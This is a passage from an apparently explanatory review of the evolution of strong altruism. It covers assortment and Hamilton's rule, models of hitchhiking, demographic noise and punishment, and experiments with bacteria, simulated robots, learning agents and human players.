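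Fontanari and Santos would probably resist this conclusion. They distinguish strong from weak altruism by the contributor's direct return on its own contribution, and warn that counting indirect returns would make the evolution of strong altruism impossible by definition. This is a fair defence of their terminology. Their result shows that a game's payoffs can be a misleading guide to what selection favours when reproduction does not simply follow those payoffs, but not that selection can favour a trait that reduces its bearer's reproduction in random groups.

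The required benefits are also very large. Fontanari and Santos suggest two settings where benefits of this size might occur. One is the co-infection of a cell by several viruses, which can exchange genetic material as they copy themselves. The other is early molecular evolution, where an enzyme could speed up copying by many orders of magnitude.

### Altruism genes that travel with useful ones

Cooperators may also differ from defectors at other genes. Santos and Szathmáry placed a gene for strong altruism in the middle of a chromosome with up to 64 other genes, each with three variants. One variant of each of these other genes was best for the individual, but groups with a mixture of variants had more offspring. Selection therefore preserved chromosomes that complemented each other, and an altruism gene on one of them could persist along with it, which geneticists call hitchhiking.

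With random groups of four, 64 neighbouring genes and a recombination rate of 0.005 between adjacent ones, the altruism gene took over the population in five of 8,652 introductions, an estimated 5.78 per 10,000. It had never taken over without the neighbouring genes.

Recombination limits the effect, because it separates the altruism gene from useful neighbouring genes. At recombination rates of 0.001 or less, the gene could persist for a long time without taking over. In one run with eight other genes and no recombination, the population settled into three types of chromosome, and the one with the altruism gene made up 28 per cent. At rates of 0.1 or more, the gene quickly disappeared. With random groups of 16 or more, selection between groups no longer preserves complementary chromosomes, because all the groups contain a similar mixture of variants.

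This model passes both parts of the test. R for the altruism gene stays just below zero, and altruists do worse than they would without the gene. But selection still works against altruism. With hitchhiking, the altruism gene takes over rarely, where otherwise it would almost never do so. A gene with no effect, starting at the same share of about 5 per cent, would take over in about 500 of every 10,000 introductions, almost ninety times as often as the altruism gene does.

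Santos and Szathmáry show that a defector with the same combination of useful variants can invade the altruists, so they offer hitchhiking as an explanation of how altruism might start, not how it lasts. They also used strong selection to keep the computing time manageable. In a simplified version of the model with a very large population and no initial association between the genes, the altruism gene always disappears.

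### Cooperators that make the population larger

In small populations, chance can give cooperators better odds of taking over than defectors if cooperators increase the number of individuals a habitat can support.

Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, give a simple version of the argument. Suppose a habitat supports N_D individuals when all are defectors and a larger number, N_C, when all are cooperators. In a population of N, a single mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1/N chance of taking over, and a small cost c lowers this by about c/2. A lone cooperator therefore takes over a population of defectors with a probability of about 1/N_D − c/2, while a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with a probability of about 1/N_C + c/2. The cooperator has better odds if

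c < 1/N_D − 1/N_C.

If a population can support 90 defectors or 100 cooperators, the cost must be below 0.11 per cent of fitness, and if it can support 900 or 1,000, below 0.011 per cent. Without random fluctuations, cooperators always lose. *Noise driven emergence of cooperative behavior* (2014) applies the same idea to separate generations, where the number of cooperators in one generation determines the size of the next.

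Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, modelled the production and decay of the public good explicitly. In the notation used here, their condition is that production must reduce the birth rate by a fraction smaller than ln(N_C/N_D)/N_D. Even if producers double the population from 100 to 200, the reduction can be at most 0.7 per cent. They conclude that the effect is unrealistic for well-mixed yeast cultures, which are far too large.

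Neither well-mixed model has positive assortment, but it is less clear that the altruism is strong. In the first example, 100 cooperators make room for ten more individuals, or 0.1 per cooperator. Split equally among about 95 individuals, that 0.1 gives each roughly 0.001, which is also roughly the highest cost a cooperator can bear. By this rough count, cooperators have the better odds only when each one's share of its own contribution covers the cost of making it, as in weak altruism. If cooperators could not use their own contributions, as in an others-only game, the highest cost they could bear would shrink or fall to zero.

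Both teams found a stronger effect in populations divided into patches with rare migration. Constable and colleagues calculated that this division doubles the permitted cost, and that total population size no longer matters if each patch is small. But when migration is this rare, one type takes over each patch before the next migrant arrives. Cooperators then live almost entirely with cooperators, so R is close to 1 and the model is no longer an example of altruism spreading without assortment.

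### Whether better odds of invasion are enough

McLeod and Day (2019), in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, object to comparing only the chances that single mutants take over, because larger populations also produce more mutants. If helping costs nothing, a population of 90 defectors produces cooperator mutants at a rate of 90μ, where μ is the mutation rate per individual, and each takes over with probability 1/90. A population of 100 cooperators produces defector mutants at a rate of 100μ, and each takes over with probability 1/100. Both populations therefore change type at the same rate, μ, and over a long period each type dominates half the time.

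Adding a cost favours defectors. Under the approximate probabilities above, cooperators replace defectors at a rate of μ(1 − 45c), while defectors replace cooperators at a rate of μ(1 + 50c). If mutations are rare, defectors therefore dominate more than half the time at any positive cost, including costs at which a single cooperator has better odds than a single defector.

When mutations are more frequent, both types are often present, and a population tends to spend more time at the mixtures where random change is slowest. McLeod and Day measure the speed of random change by dividing the rate of births and deaths per individual by population size. Help that prevents deaths enlarges the population and slows its turnover, which gives helpers an advantage if helping does not reduce their own survival or reproduction. Help that increases births also enlarges the population but speeds up its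 turnover. If the population grows by 10 per cent and turnover by 20 per cent, random change becomes about 9 per cent faster, which puts helpers at a disadvantage.

*Eco-evolutionary dynamics for finite populations and the noise-induced reversal of selection* (Bhat and Guttal, 2024) gives a more general analysis, separating two ways in which random births and deaths can push evolution in one direction. One operates over short periods, while the other, which includes the effect that McLeod and Day describe, appears only over long periods.

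A larger supply of mutants can also help cooperators. *Altruists Proliferate Even at a Selective Disadvantage within Their Own Niche* considers rare mutations that let their carriers colonise a new niche. Such a mutation is more likely to occur while the population is large, which is when altruists are common. If a population alternates between equally long periods with 100 altruists and with 50 defectors, two-thirds of the mutations would occur in altruists, although they dominate only half the time. This is another form of hitchhiking, because altruism spreads with a mutation that is useful for a different reason.

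### Survival and unequal luck

Cooperators may also be the only survivors because populations with defectors die out. In *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size*, McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues (2017) simulated a population that starts with five cooperators and five defectors. Only the cooperators can sustain themselves. Each cooperator gives up 0.1 to produce a benefit of 0.2, which everyone shares equally, so its own share in a population of ten is only 0.02.

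In about 15 per cent of runs, the defectors happened to die out first and the cooperators grew to a large population. In the rest, the whole population died out. Selection favoured defectors whenever both types were present, and the defectors reduced the cooperators' chances of survival. Without defectors, five cooperators would establish a lasting population about 60 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only the surviving populations would see only cooperators, even though defectors usually prevail in mixed populations.

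McAvoy and colleagues found that when mutation keeps producing both cooperators and defectors, selection can increase the number of cooperators while reducing their share of the population. Whether cooperation has "spread" then depends on whether one measures their number or their share.

Chance can also favour cooperators if their numbers of offspring vary less than those of defectors. In *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2022), higher payoffs increase both the mean and the variance of the number of offspring. Defectors have higher payoffs, so their numbers fluctuate more. Fluctuations lower a type's average share of the population because an increase in its numbers also enlarges the total. For example, a type with 50 of 100 individuals rises to 58.3 per cent if it gains 20, but falls to 37.5 per cent if it loses 20. The average of the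 two is 47.9 per cent.

Selection favours cooperators in this model if each additional expected offspring from the game raises the variance in offspring number by more than the number of individuals the habitat supports. In a habitat that supports 100 individuals, the variance must rise by more than 100. It rises by only 1 under the usual assumption that offspring are born singly and independently. For selection to favour cooperators, individuals with higher payoffs would need to have something like fewer but much larger litters.

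Here R is close to zero and contributors have fewer expected offspring, but their help does not cause the trait to spread. The benefit b does not appear in the condition, and once the variance is large enough, a higher cost c improves the cooperators' chances. By the same formula, a trait that had the same cost but helped nobody would do just as well.

### Repeated games in shrinking groups

Strong altruism can become weak altruism when groups lose members. Wardil and Amaral (2018), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, studied a repeated whole-group game in which each player either always cooperates or always defects. After each round, every player stays with the same probability w, regardless of how anyone has played, and those who leave do not return. The game ends when fewer than two players remain or after a maximum number of rounds.

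If b is eight times c and the group starts with ten players, contributing is strong altruism until the group has shrunk to eight players, and weak altruism from then on. Players are less likely to be present in later rounds, but each contribution in those rounds returns more to the contributor. In a large population, these effects combine into the condition that the average group size over all rounds must be below b/c.

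With groups of ten and at most ten rounds, cooperators do best when w is about 0.77. The average group size is then about four, so a benefit of eight times the cost is more than enough for contributors to gain from their own contributions. If players almost always stay, the game reaches its last round before the group has shrunk much. If they leave too quickly, there are few rounds in which contributing benefits the contributor.

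Leaving does not depend on behaviour, so it creates no assortment. But cooperators spread only if they earn back over the whole game what they lose in the early rounds, which makes the strategy weakly altruistic over a lifetime. They cannot earn back these losses with an others-only good, because a contributor's share of its own contribution is zero in a group of any size.

### Punishment in a compulsory game

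Besides assortment, researchers have proposed punishment as a way to sustain contributions to an others-only good. Punishers contribute and then pay to fine each defector in their group. Suppose groups of four form at random, c is 0.1, b is 0.3, and each punisher pays 0.03 to fine a defector 0.1.

A population of punishers resists defectors. A lone defector keeps the 0.1 it would have contributed but loses 0.3 when its three groupmates punish it. But in a population of defectors, a lone punisher loses 0.1 by contributing and 0.09 by punishing its three groupmates, while most defectors never meet it. With only these two types, punishers spread once they make up more than about 49 per cent of the population.

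R is zero in both cases. When punishers are common, punishing is still a sacrifice, but contributing no longer is, because it saves the contributor more in fines than it costs. A third type, the plain cooperator, contributes without punishing and so avoids the 0.03 that a punisher loses for each defector. It does better than punishers when defectors are present and equally well when they are absent.

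If everyone must take part, the population returns to defection. When there are no defectors, cooperators who do not punish can replace punishers by chance. Defectors then invade these cooperators, and neither cooperators nor punishers can easily invade the defectors.

### Punishment when participation is optional

The outcome changes if individuals can stay out of the game. Suppose non-participants receive a safe income of 0.1, which is more than the zero each player receives in a group of all defectors but less than the 0.2 each receives in a group of all contributors. If only one individual in a group wants to play, there is no game and that individual also receives 0.1.

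Non-participants can now replace defectors. Contributors can then replace non-participants, because a lone contributor loses nothing and two that meet earn 0.2 each. If the new contributors are plain cooperators, defectors invade again and the cycle restarts, but defectors cannot invade if the new contributors are punishers.

To calculate how much time a population spends in each state, suppose 100 individuals copy one another, always preferring the strategy with the higher average payoff and choosing at random when payoffs are equal. All new strategies are equally likely to appear, but they appear so rarely that each disappears or takes over before the next arrives.

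| Current population | Mutants that can take over, and their chance of doing so | Share of time in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | Defector (certain), punisher (1 in 100) | 2% |
| Defectors | Non-participant (certain) | 2% |
| Non-participants | Plain cooperator (1 in 2), punisher (1 in 2) | 2% |
| Punishers | Plain cooperator (1 in 100) | 94% |

Removing the option to stay out leaves the population in the second row permanently. With weaker selection the percentages would be less extreme.

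Punishing lowers a punisher's own payoff, but in the optional game this loss is seldom large. Non-participants have usually replaced the defectors before punishers arrive, and afterwards punishers only have to punish an occasional new defector. Cooperators who don't punish benefit from this protection without bearing the loss, and when they replace punishers by chance, the protection ends.

Optional participation would also help a whole-group good because a group with few participants is small, and contributing may then be only weakly altruistic. That explanation does not apply to an others-only good. R between contributors and defectors is zero, but help is not spread evenly. While the population contains only contributors and non-participants, contributors receive all the help, so the assortment of help is 1. This assortment arises because only participants can use the good. If non-participants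 could use it while keeping their safe income, they would always do better than plain cooperators, and contributors could not replace them.

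## Experiments with microbes, artificial agents and people

The clearest evidence about strong altruism comes from experiments on cells that die while helping others. In many other experiments the helper gets something back, so assortment may explain only part of its success.

### Salmonella in the gut wall

In 2008 Martin Ackermann and colleagues proposed that some cells of *Salmonella typhimurium*, a bacterium that infects the gut, sacrifice themselves for the rest. These cells invade the gut wall and trigger inflammation, which clears away competing bacteria and benefits the *Salmonella* still in the gut cavity. According to a commentary in the Evolution and Medicine Review (2008), the invading cells are almost certain to die.

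The invaders are genetically identical to the cells that stay behind. Random variation in gene activity (phenotypic noise) switches the invasion genes on in some cells and leaves them off in others. If a gene made all its carriers invade, none would remain to benefit and the gene would disappear, no matter how strong the assortment was.

Adding R to the earlier formula for suicidal help shows how many carriers can die. If each carrier dies before reproducing with probability q, and each death gives a total benefit b to the other members of the group, a rare carrier's expected fitness is

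(1 − q)(1 + qbR),

which exceeds 1 if (1 − q)bR > 1.

With b = 4 and R = 0.5, a gene that kills a quarter of its carriers gives them an average fitness of 1.125 and spreads. A gene that kills half of them gives an average fitness of 1 and neither spreads nor declines, while one that kills three-quarters gives 0.625 and declines. If R is zero, the gene declines at every value of q above zero, so noise alone is not enough for it to spread.

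Ackermann and colleagues also concluded that self-destructive help needs both noise and assortment. The commentary suggests that assortment can arise because a few cells sometimes start a *Salmonella* infection. The team's experiments tested the model's assumptions but did not compare how the gene fares at different values of R.

Cells that keep the invasion genes switched off also protect virulence from cheats. *Rampant Cheating by Pathogens?* describes an experiment with a *Salmonella* strain engineered to have fewer such cells. Mutants that never cause inflammation took over sooner, the inflammation ended early, and the bacteria disappeared from the gut. Cells with the genes switched off avoid the burden of virulence, so they can compete with these mutants while still passing on the genes.

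Even so, cheats can win within a single host. In *Impact of horizontal gene transfer on emergence and stability of cooperative virulence*, Bakkeren, Gül and colleagues (2022) put *hilD*, the gene that switches on virulence, on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They gave mice about 100 donor cells with the plasmid and 10,000 recipient cells without it. Neither strain could cause inflammation by itself, because the recipients lacked *hilD* and the donors lacked other genes that virulence requires.

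By the second day, 97 per cent of the recipients in a typical mouse had acquired the plasmid, and inflammation peaked on the third. Mutations then disabled *hilD* on the plasmid, and the share of virulent cells fell. It fell faster when the team used a version of the gene that reduced the cell's fitness more. The mice with virulent bacteria did not shed significantly more *Salmonella* than the control mice, so the experiment did not reveal a gain in transmission that could offset the loss within each host. Bakkeren and colleagues conclude that virulence that reduces a cell's fitness needs further support to last, such as new infections that each start from very few cells.

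### Bacteria that die to stop a virus

Bacteria can also help their neighbours by dying before a virus has finished copying itself inside them. Two teams tested this with phages, viruses that infect bacteria and burst them to release new copies. Each team let a suicidal strain of *E. coli* compete with one that lacked the suicide mechanism. Both changed assortment by changing how much the cells mixed, but neither reported R.

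Fukuyo, Sasaki and Kobayashi (2012), in *Success of a suicidal defense strategy against infection in a structured habitat*, used a suicidal strain of bacteria, with an enzyme that cuts up the cell's own DNA once a particular phage has entered. They placed about 100 million cells either in soft agar, where each cell's descendants form a small colony, or in a well-mixed liquid. In the agar, the suicidal strain rose from one cell per thousand of the other strain to one per ten within 16 hours. The ratio barely changed without the phage. Microscope images showed the phage destroying colonies of the other strain while suicidal colonies kept growing.

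In the liquid, the ratio of suicidal to common cells fell from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand. By the end, mutants resistant to the phage had almost completely replaced the original cells of both strains, so this fall does not measure the disadvantage of suicide. At the start, about three cells in a million were resistant. The common strain therefore had about 270 resistant cells, while the 100,000 suicidal cells would usually have had none, so their resistance had to arise by a new mutation. In simulations with 10 billion cells, enough for both strains to include resistant cells from the start, the ratio was no more likely to fall than to rise.

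The suicidal strain gained most in the agar when it was rare. When it greatly outnumbered the other strain, the phage could not spread, so the other strain was also safe and the suicidal strain could not eliminate it. Some phages evolved that no longer triggered suicide, and these entirely replaced the original phage in the liquid when suicidal cells were common at the start.

*Evolution of suicide as a defence strategy against pathogens* (Berngruber, Lion and Gandon, 2013) used a natural suicide gene called *Lit*. When the phage T6 infects a cell with this gene, an enzyme stops the cell from making proteins, and the cell dies before the phage can finish copying itself. In 70 minutes, an infected culture without the gene released about 500 million phages per millilitre, while a culture with it released about 20.

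The team grew equal numbers of both types on agar plates and added phages at spots about three millimetres apart. They left some plates undisturbed and shook others with steel beads for 30 seconds or 24 hours. They also added a layer of salt solution to some of the plates shaken for 24 hours to break up the remaining clusters.

Berngruber and colleagues measured fitness by how much the ratio of *Lit* cells to other cells changed. Without phages, this ratio fell to 0.29 times its starting value, which would take *Lit* from half of the cells to about 22 per cent. With phages and 30 seconds of shaking, it rose to 2.81 times its starting value, which would take *Lit* from half to about 74 per cent. Even with phages present, *Lit* lost on undisturbed plates, where assortment did not help because the phages did not spread far enough to matter, and on the most thoroughly mixed plates, where *Lit*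 cells no longer lived near each other.

The gain after 30 seconds of shaking is based on three plates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the figure of 2.81 is about 0.9 to 4.7, which just includes 1, the value that would mean no change. But the whole interval is far above the 0.29 that the team found without phages.

In both experiments the dead cell got nothing back, although dying may have reduced its fitness very little. An infected cell without the suicide mechanism usually dies too, only later. In Berngruber and colleagues' model of a well-mixed population, suicide makes no difference to a gene's success if carrying the mechanism doesn't reduce fitness, and the gene declines if carrying it does. The strong altruism of *Lit* therefore lies mainly in the fitness that every carrier loses, infected or not. This loss was probably larger than in nature because the engineered cells made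 unusually large amounts of the protein. Granato and Foster likewise note that the *E. coli* cells that burst and released toxins in their experiments were going to die anyway.

### Groups founded by one or two cells

Wen and colleagues built an *E. coli* system in which bursting cells release an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic. They varied the number of cells founding each group and worked out how small that number had to be for the bursting strain to increase.

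A robot distributed a mixture of bursting and non-bursting cells at random among hundreds of tiny wells. After the cells had multiplied for 48 hours, the robot diluted every well to the same density and added the antibiotic 75 minutes later. Forty-four hours after that, it pooled equal volumes from the wells, so wells with more surviving cells contributed more to the next generation.

Let λ be the average number of founders per well, including wells that received none. Wen and colleagues' calculation assumes that only non-bursting cells survive in mixed wells, that nothing grows back in wells without bursting cells, and that mixed wells and wells with only bursting cells end up equally full. If half the founders are bursting cells, their formula gives a threshold of λ = 1.39. At that value, on average, a quarter of the wells are empty, a quarter have only bursting cells, a quarter have only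 non-bursting cells and a quarter have both. After the antibiotic, only the wells that received bursting cells recover. The wells with only bursting cells yield bursting cells and the mixed wells yield the same number of non-bursting cells, so the mixture stays at half and half.

Wen and colleagues gave the threshold as about 1.5 and found the same value in the experiment. The bursting strain increased with fewer founders, decreased with more, and persisted over several rounds.

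The founders came together at random, so R among them was zero. If all the founders in a well multiply equally, R at the threshold rises to about 0.69 by the time the antibiotic arrives, because most cells in a well descend from the same one or two founders. Lasting groups produce this kind of assortment through common descent, although Wen and colleagues present their result as an extension of group selection theory.

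The same assumptions give a threshold for any starting share p of bursting cells: λ must be below ln(1/p)/(1 − p).

| Bursting cells among the founders | Highest average number of founders per well |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.05 |

When bursting cells are rare, they can tolerate more founders per well, because most non-bursting cells are in wells with no bursting cells to protect them. With an average of two founders per well, the bursting strain should settle at about a fifth of the population. It can take over completely only if the average is at most one.

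With two founders per well, the bursting strain also did better as the dose of antibiotic rose. At higher doses, wells with only bursting cells still recovered fully, but mixed wells had too little enzyme to protect the non-bursting cells as well as at lower doses.

A mutant that kept the enzyme but stopped bursting could have distorted these results. The team exposed pure cultures of the bursting strain to the antibiotic three times and found no significant fall in the death rate, so such mutants had not become common. Three rounds are too few to rule them out in the long run.

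### Goods that the producer can also use

The best-known microbial tests of assortment use living producers. In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling let the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolve under different levels of relatedness and scales of competition. Some cells made siderophores, which scavenge iron and also benefit their producer (Kuemmerli et al., 2010), while others were mutants that made none.

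To create high relatedness, the team founded each culture with a single clone. To create low relatedness, they used two clones, so producers often shared a culture with non-producers. Under global competition, more productive cultures contributed more cells to the next round, while under local competition every culture contributed the same number.

Siderophore production increased with relatedness and decreased as competition became more local. Relatedness also had less effect when competition was more local. In cultures founded by one clone, relatedness (R) is 1, but producers gain no advantage from this if every culture contributes equally to the next round, regardless of how well it grew.

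John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler showed in 2009 that the share of producers can fall in every mixed group and still rise in the population as a whole. They engineered one strain of *E. coli* to produce a signal molecule that passes between cells and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance. A second strain responded to the signal but did not make it. In mixed cultures, non-producers grew faster than producers, but cultures with more producers grew more. When the cultures differed enough in composition, the producers' overall share rose. The team first set these differences by hand, then started cultures from very few cells so that their composition varied by chance.

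Producers in both experiments could use their own molecules, so these are not others-only goods, but contributing can still be strong altruism. In a well-mixed culture of 100 million cells, a producer gets back about one hundred-millionth of its own output. It gets back more if the molecule acts inside the cell before leaking out, but this private benefit also narrows the producers' disadvantage in mixed cultures. If producers still grow more slowly than the non-producers around them, as they did in Chuang and colleagues' mixed cultures, each producer is probably giving up more than it gets back.

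A microbe that founds a culture may leave more descendants if it produces the molecule than if it doesn't, because its descendants use one another's molecules. Such experiments show that assortment can make costly production spread, but not how much assortment would be needed for a good that benefits only others. Finding that out would require separate estimates of how much a producer benefits from its own molecules and how much it benefits from those of others.

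Evolution over a longer period can also change how well groups perform. *Myxococcus xanthus* is a bacterium that lives and feeds in groups. Freund (2023) compared populations of it that had evolved with different amounts of migration between groups. Groups from populations with little migration performed better than those from populations with regular mixing, which Freund attributes to less conflict within groups.

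### Robots that could share food

Experimenters can set costs, benefits and relatedness exactly when the organisms are artificial. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller simulated small robots that searched for food in groups of eight. Each robot's genes set the connections in a simple neural network that steered it and determined what it did with the food it collected.

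A robot could keep the reward for a food item or give it up to benefit the seven others. The reward it gave up was the cost c, and the total the others received was the benefit b. The robot got no share of this benefit, so this was an others-only good.

The team set relatedness by varying how many group members had identical genes. They combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit, from almost 0 to almost 1, and ran each combination for 500 generations. Robots with more food left more offspring across the whole population, so competition was global.

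Sharing evolved to high levels when relatedness exceeded c/b and stayed low when relatedness was below it. When the two were equal, results varied between runs, as expected if selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping.

A mutation in these robots could change how they moved, found food and shared it all at once, sometimes drastically. Hamilton's rule still predicted the outcome, which it would have been bound to do if mutations had only changed the amount of sharing by a small step. The experiment therefore shows that the rule can hold under complicated genetics. It doesn't show where assortment comes from, because the experimenters imposed the relatedness and chose constant costs and benefits.

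### Learning agents

Agents that learn during their lives have also played public goods games under controlled matching. In an early study, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018) by Jane Wang and colleagues, groups of five agents played a game in which apples grew only if someone cleaned a nearby river. Cleaning took time away from picking apples, but a cleaner could get back part of the benefit by picking some of the extra apples later.

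Each agent learned during its lifetime how to act, guided by inner rewards that evolved over generations. When each agent had its own evolved reward system and the experimenters grouped agents at random, the groups cooperated little. They did better when the experimenters grouped agents that had recently cleaned similar amounts.

The agents did best when all five in a game used the same evolved reward system, even when they were matched at random. This cooperation still involved assortment, because the reward systems evolved separately from the rest of the agent and each one met only copies of itself. R between reward systems was therefore 1, and a reward system that encouraged cleaning received the full benefit of the cleaning it caused.

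In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi let agents choose whom to play with after seeing how others had behaved. The agents learned to cooperate and to respond in kind. They played in pairs and gained from being chosen, so a cooperator could recover what it gave up by helping. The result is therefore evidence for conditional help, not for strong altruism.

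### People sorted by how much they give

Experiments with people measure earnings instead of offspring, so they can show whether assortment makes generosity profitable, but not whether a gene for generosity would spread.

In *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success* (Junikka, Molleman and colleagues, 2017), 240 people, mostly university students, played a whole-group game in fifteen sessions of sixteen. In every round, each member of a group of four received 20 points and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four. Contributors got back only half a point for each point they gave, so contributing was strong altruism within a single round.

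The first ten rounds used new random groups each time, and the experimenters used each person's average contribution to measure their willingness to cooperate. The next fifteen rounds used fixed groups. In some sessions, the four most cooperative people formed one group, the next four another, and so on, while in others the groups were random. If one counts the top eight people in each session as cooperators, R is 1 for the sorted groups and averages −1/15 for random groups drawn from sixteen people.

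In the sorted groups, people who had contributed more in the first stage earned more in the second. The slope of this relationship was 1.88 when people did not know about the sorting and 1.78 when they did. In the random groups it was 0.19, with a confidence interval from −1.03 to 1.41, so there was no clear relationship.

The payoffs explain most of this difference. If all four members of a group contribute one more point, each gains a point. If only one does, that person loses half a point and the others gain half a point each. Unconditional contributors in random groups should therefore have earned less than the others, but they did not, possibly because the groups stayed together for fifteen rounds and everyone could see what the others had given. Because players could respond to one another, the experiment does not separate the effect of assortment from that of reciprocity.

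The least cooperative people contributed less when grouped together than when in random groups, and the most cooperative tended to contribute more. Contributions still declined over time in all groups. Telling people they were in a group of similar contributors made no detectable difference, even in the first round after the announcement. Junikka and colleagues cite work by Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni that also suggests such information does not affect the overall level of cooperation.

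### Assortment among friends

Researchers have looked for assortment outside the laboratory in social networks, where no experimenter sorts people by their contributions. Kim, Holman and Goodreau (2015), in *Using Social Network Methods to Test for Assortment of Prosociality*, asked students in one year of a South Korean high school to name up to seven close friends and to rate themselves on statements about helping others. They divided the 238 students into a more prosocial and a less prosocial half.

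Kim and colleagues report a considerable level of assortment. They define it in the same way as R, but their own counts put R at almost exactly zero:

| | Students | Friends named per student | Share of those friends who were more prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prosocial students | 115 | 3.8 | 49.3% |
| Less prosocial students | 123 | 3.2 | 50.4% |

The difference between the two shares gives an R of about −0.01. There were more friendships between prosocial students than expected because prosocial students named more friends of both kinds, whereas Kim and colleagues had assumed that both halves would name the same number.

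Their statistical models do not establish assortment. In the first, which separated the number of friends from the similarity between friends, students with similar scores were not significantly more likely to be friends, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. In the second, friendships were more likely when the product of the two students' scores was high. However, this model had no separate term for prosocial students naming more friends, which would also produce this result.

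The study's authors acknowledge other limits. Students rated themselves, and friendship is only a rough sign of who helps whom. A single survey also cannot show whether prosocial students chose each other or made each other more prosocial.

Better evidence for assortment comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. According to Kim and colleagues, Coren Apicella and her team found in 2012 that altruists there tended to have ties to other altruists, and non-altruists to non-altruists. Altruists did not have more ties overall, so popularity does not explain the result. But we cannot infer the costs and benefits of the help that friends exchange from their similarity, so we cannot tell whether R exceeds c/b.

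### Genetic and cultural differences between groups

If friends become more generous by imitating each other, generous people will tend to be connected even if they do not share a gene for altruism. This assortment of behaviour may help a custom spread by imitation, but it can help a gene spread only if the gene's carriers receive more help than other people do.

The distinction matters even more for differences between whole societies. Smith explains that people have migrated between groups so much that genetic group selection is unlikely to have played a major role in human evolution. Migrants bring their genes with them but can adopt their new group's customs, so cultural differences can survive migration if newcomers copy the majority or the group punishes people who break its norms.

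In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used genetic data and a survey of values to compare genetic and cultural differences between pairs of neighbouring countries. About 8 per cent of the variation in survey answers lay between the countries, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the genetic variation. In large groups, the fraction of variation that lies between groups is nearly the same as R. An others-only good would therefore need a benefit of more than 12 times its cost to spread through cultural differences of this size, and more than 200 times its cost to spread through the genetic ones.

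These figures are only a guide to what selection between groups could do. The survey did not measure costly help, and two countries can differ in their values without the more cooperative one growing faster or attracting more imitators.

Cultural group selection may not involve strong altruism. In many models, punishment or conformity first makes cooperation stable within each group, and competition between groups then favours those with the most productive norms. Cooperating is not a sacrifice when fines exceed the cost of cooperating, as in the punishment game. Smith doubts that people simply adopt their group's norms, and argues that they often evaluate and reshape them out of self-interest. Because individuals usually do well when their group does, they may build cooperative institutions without being strong altruists.
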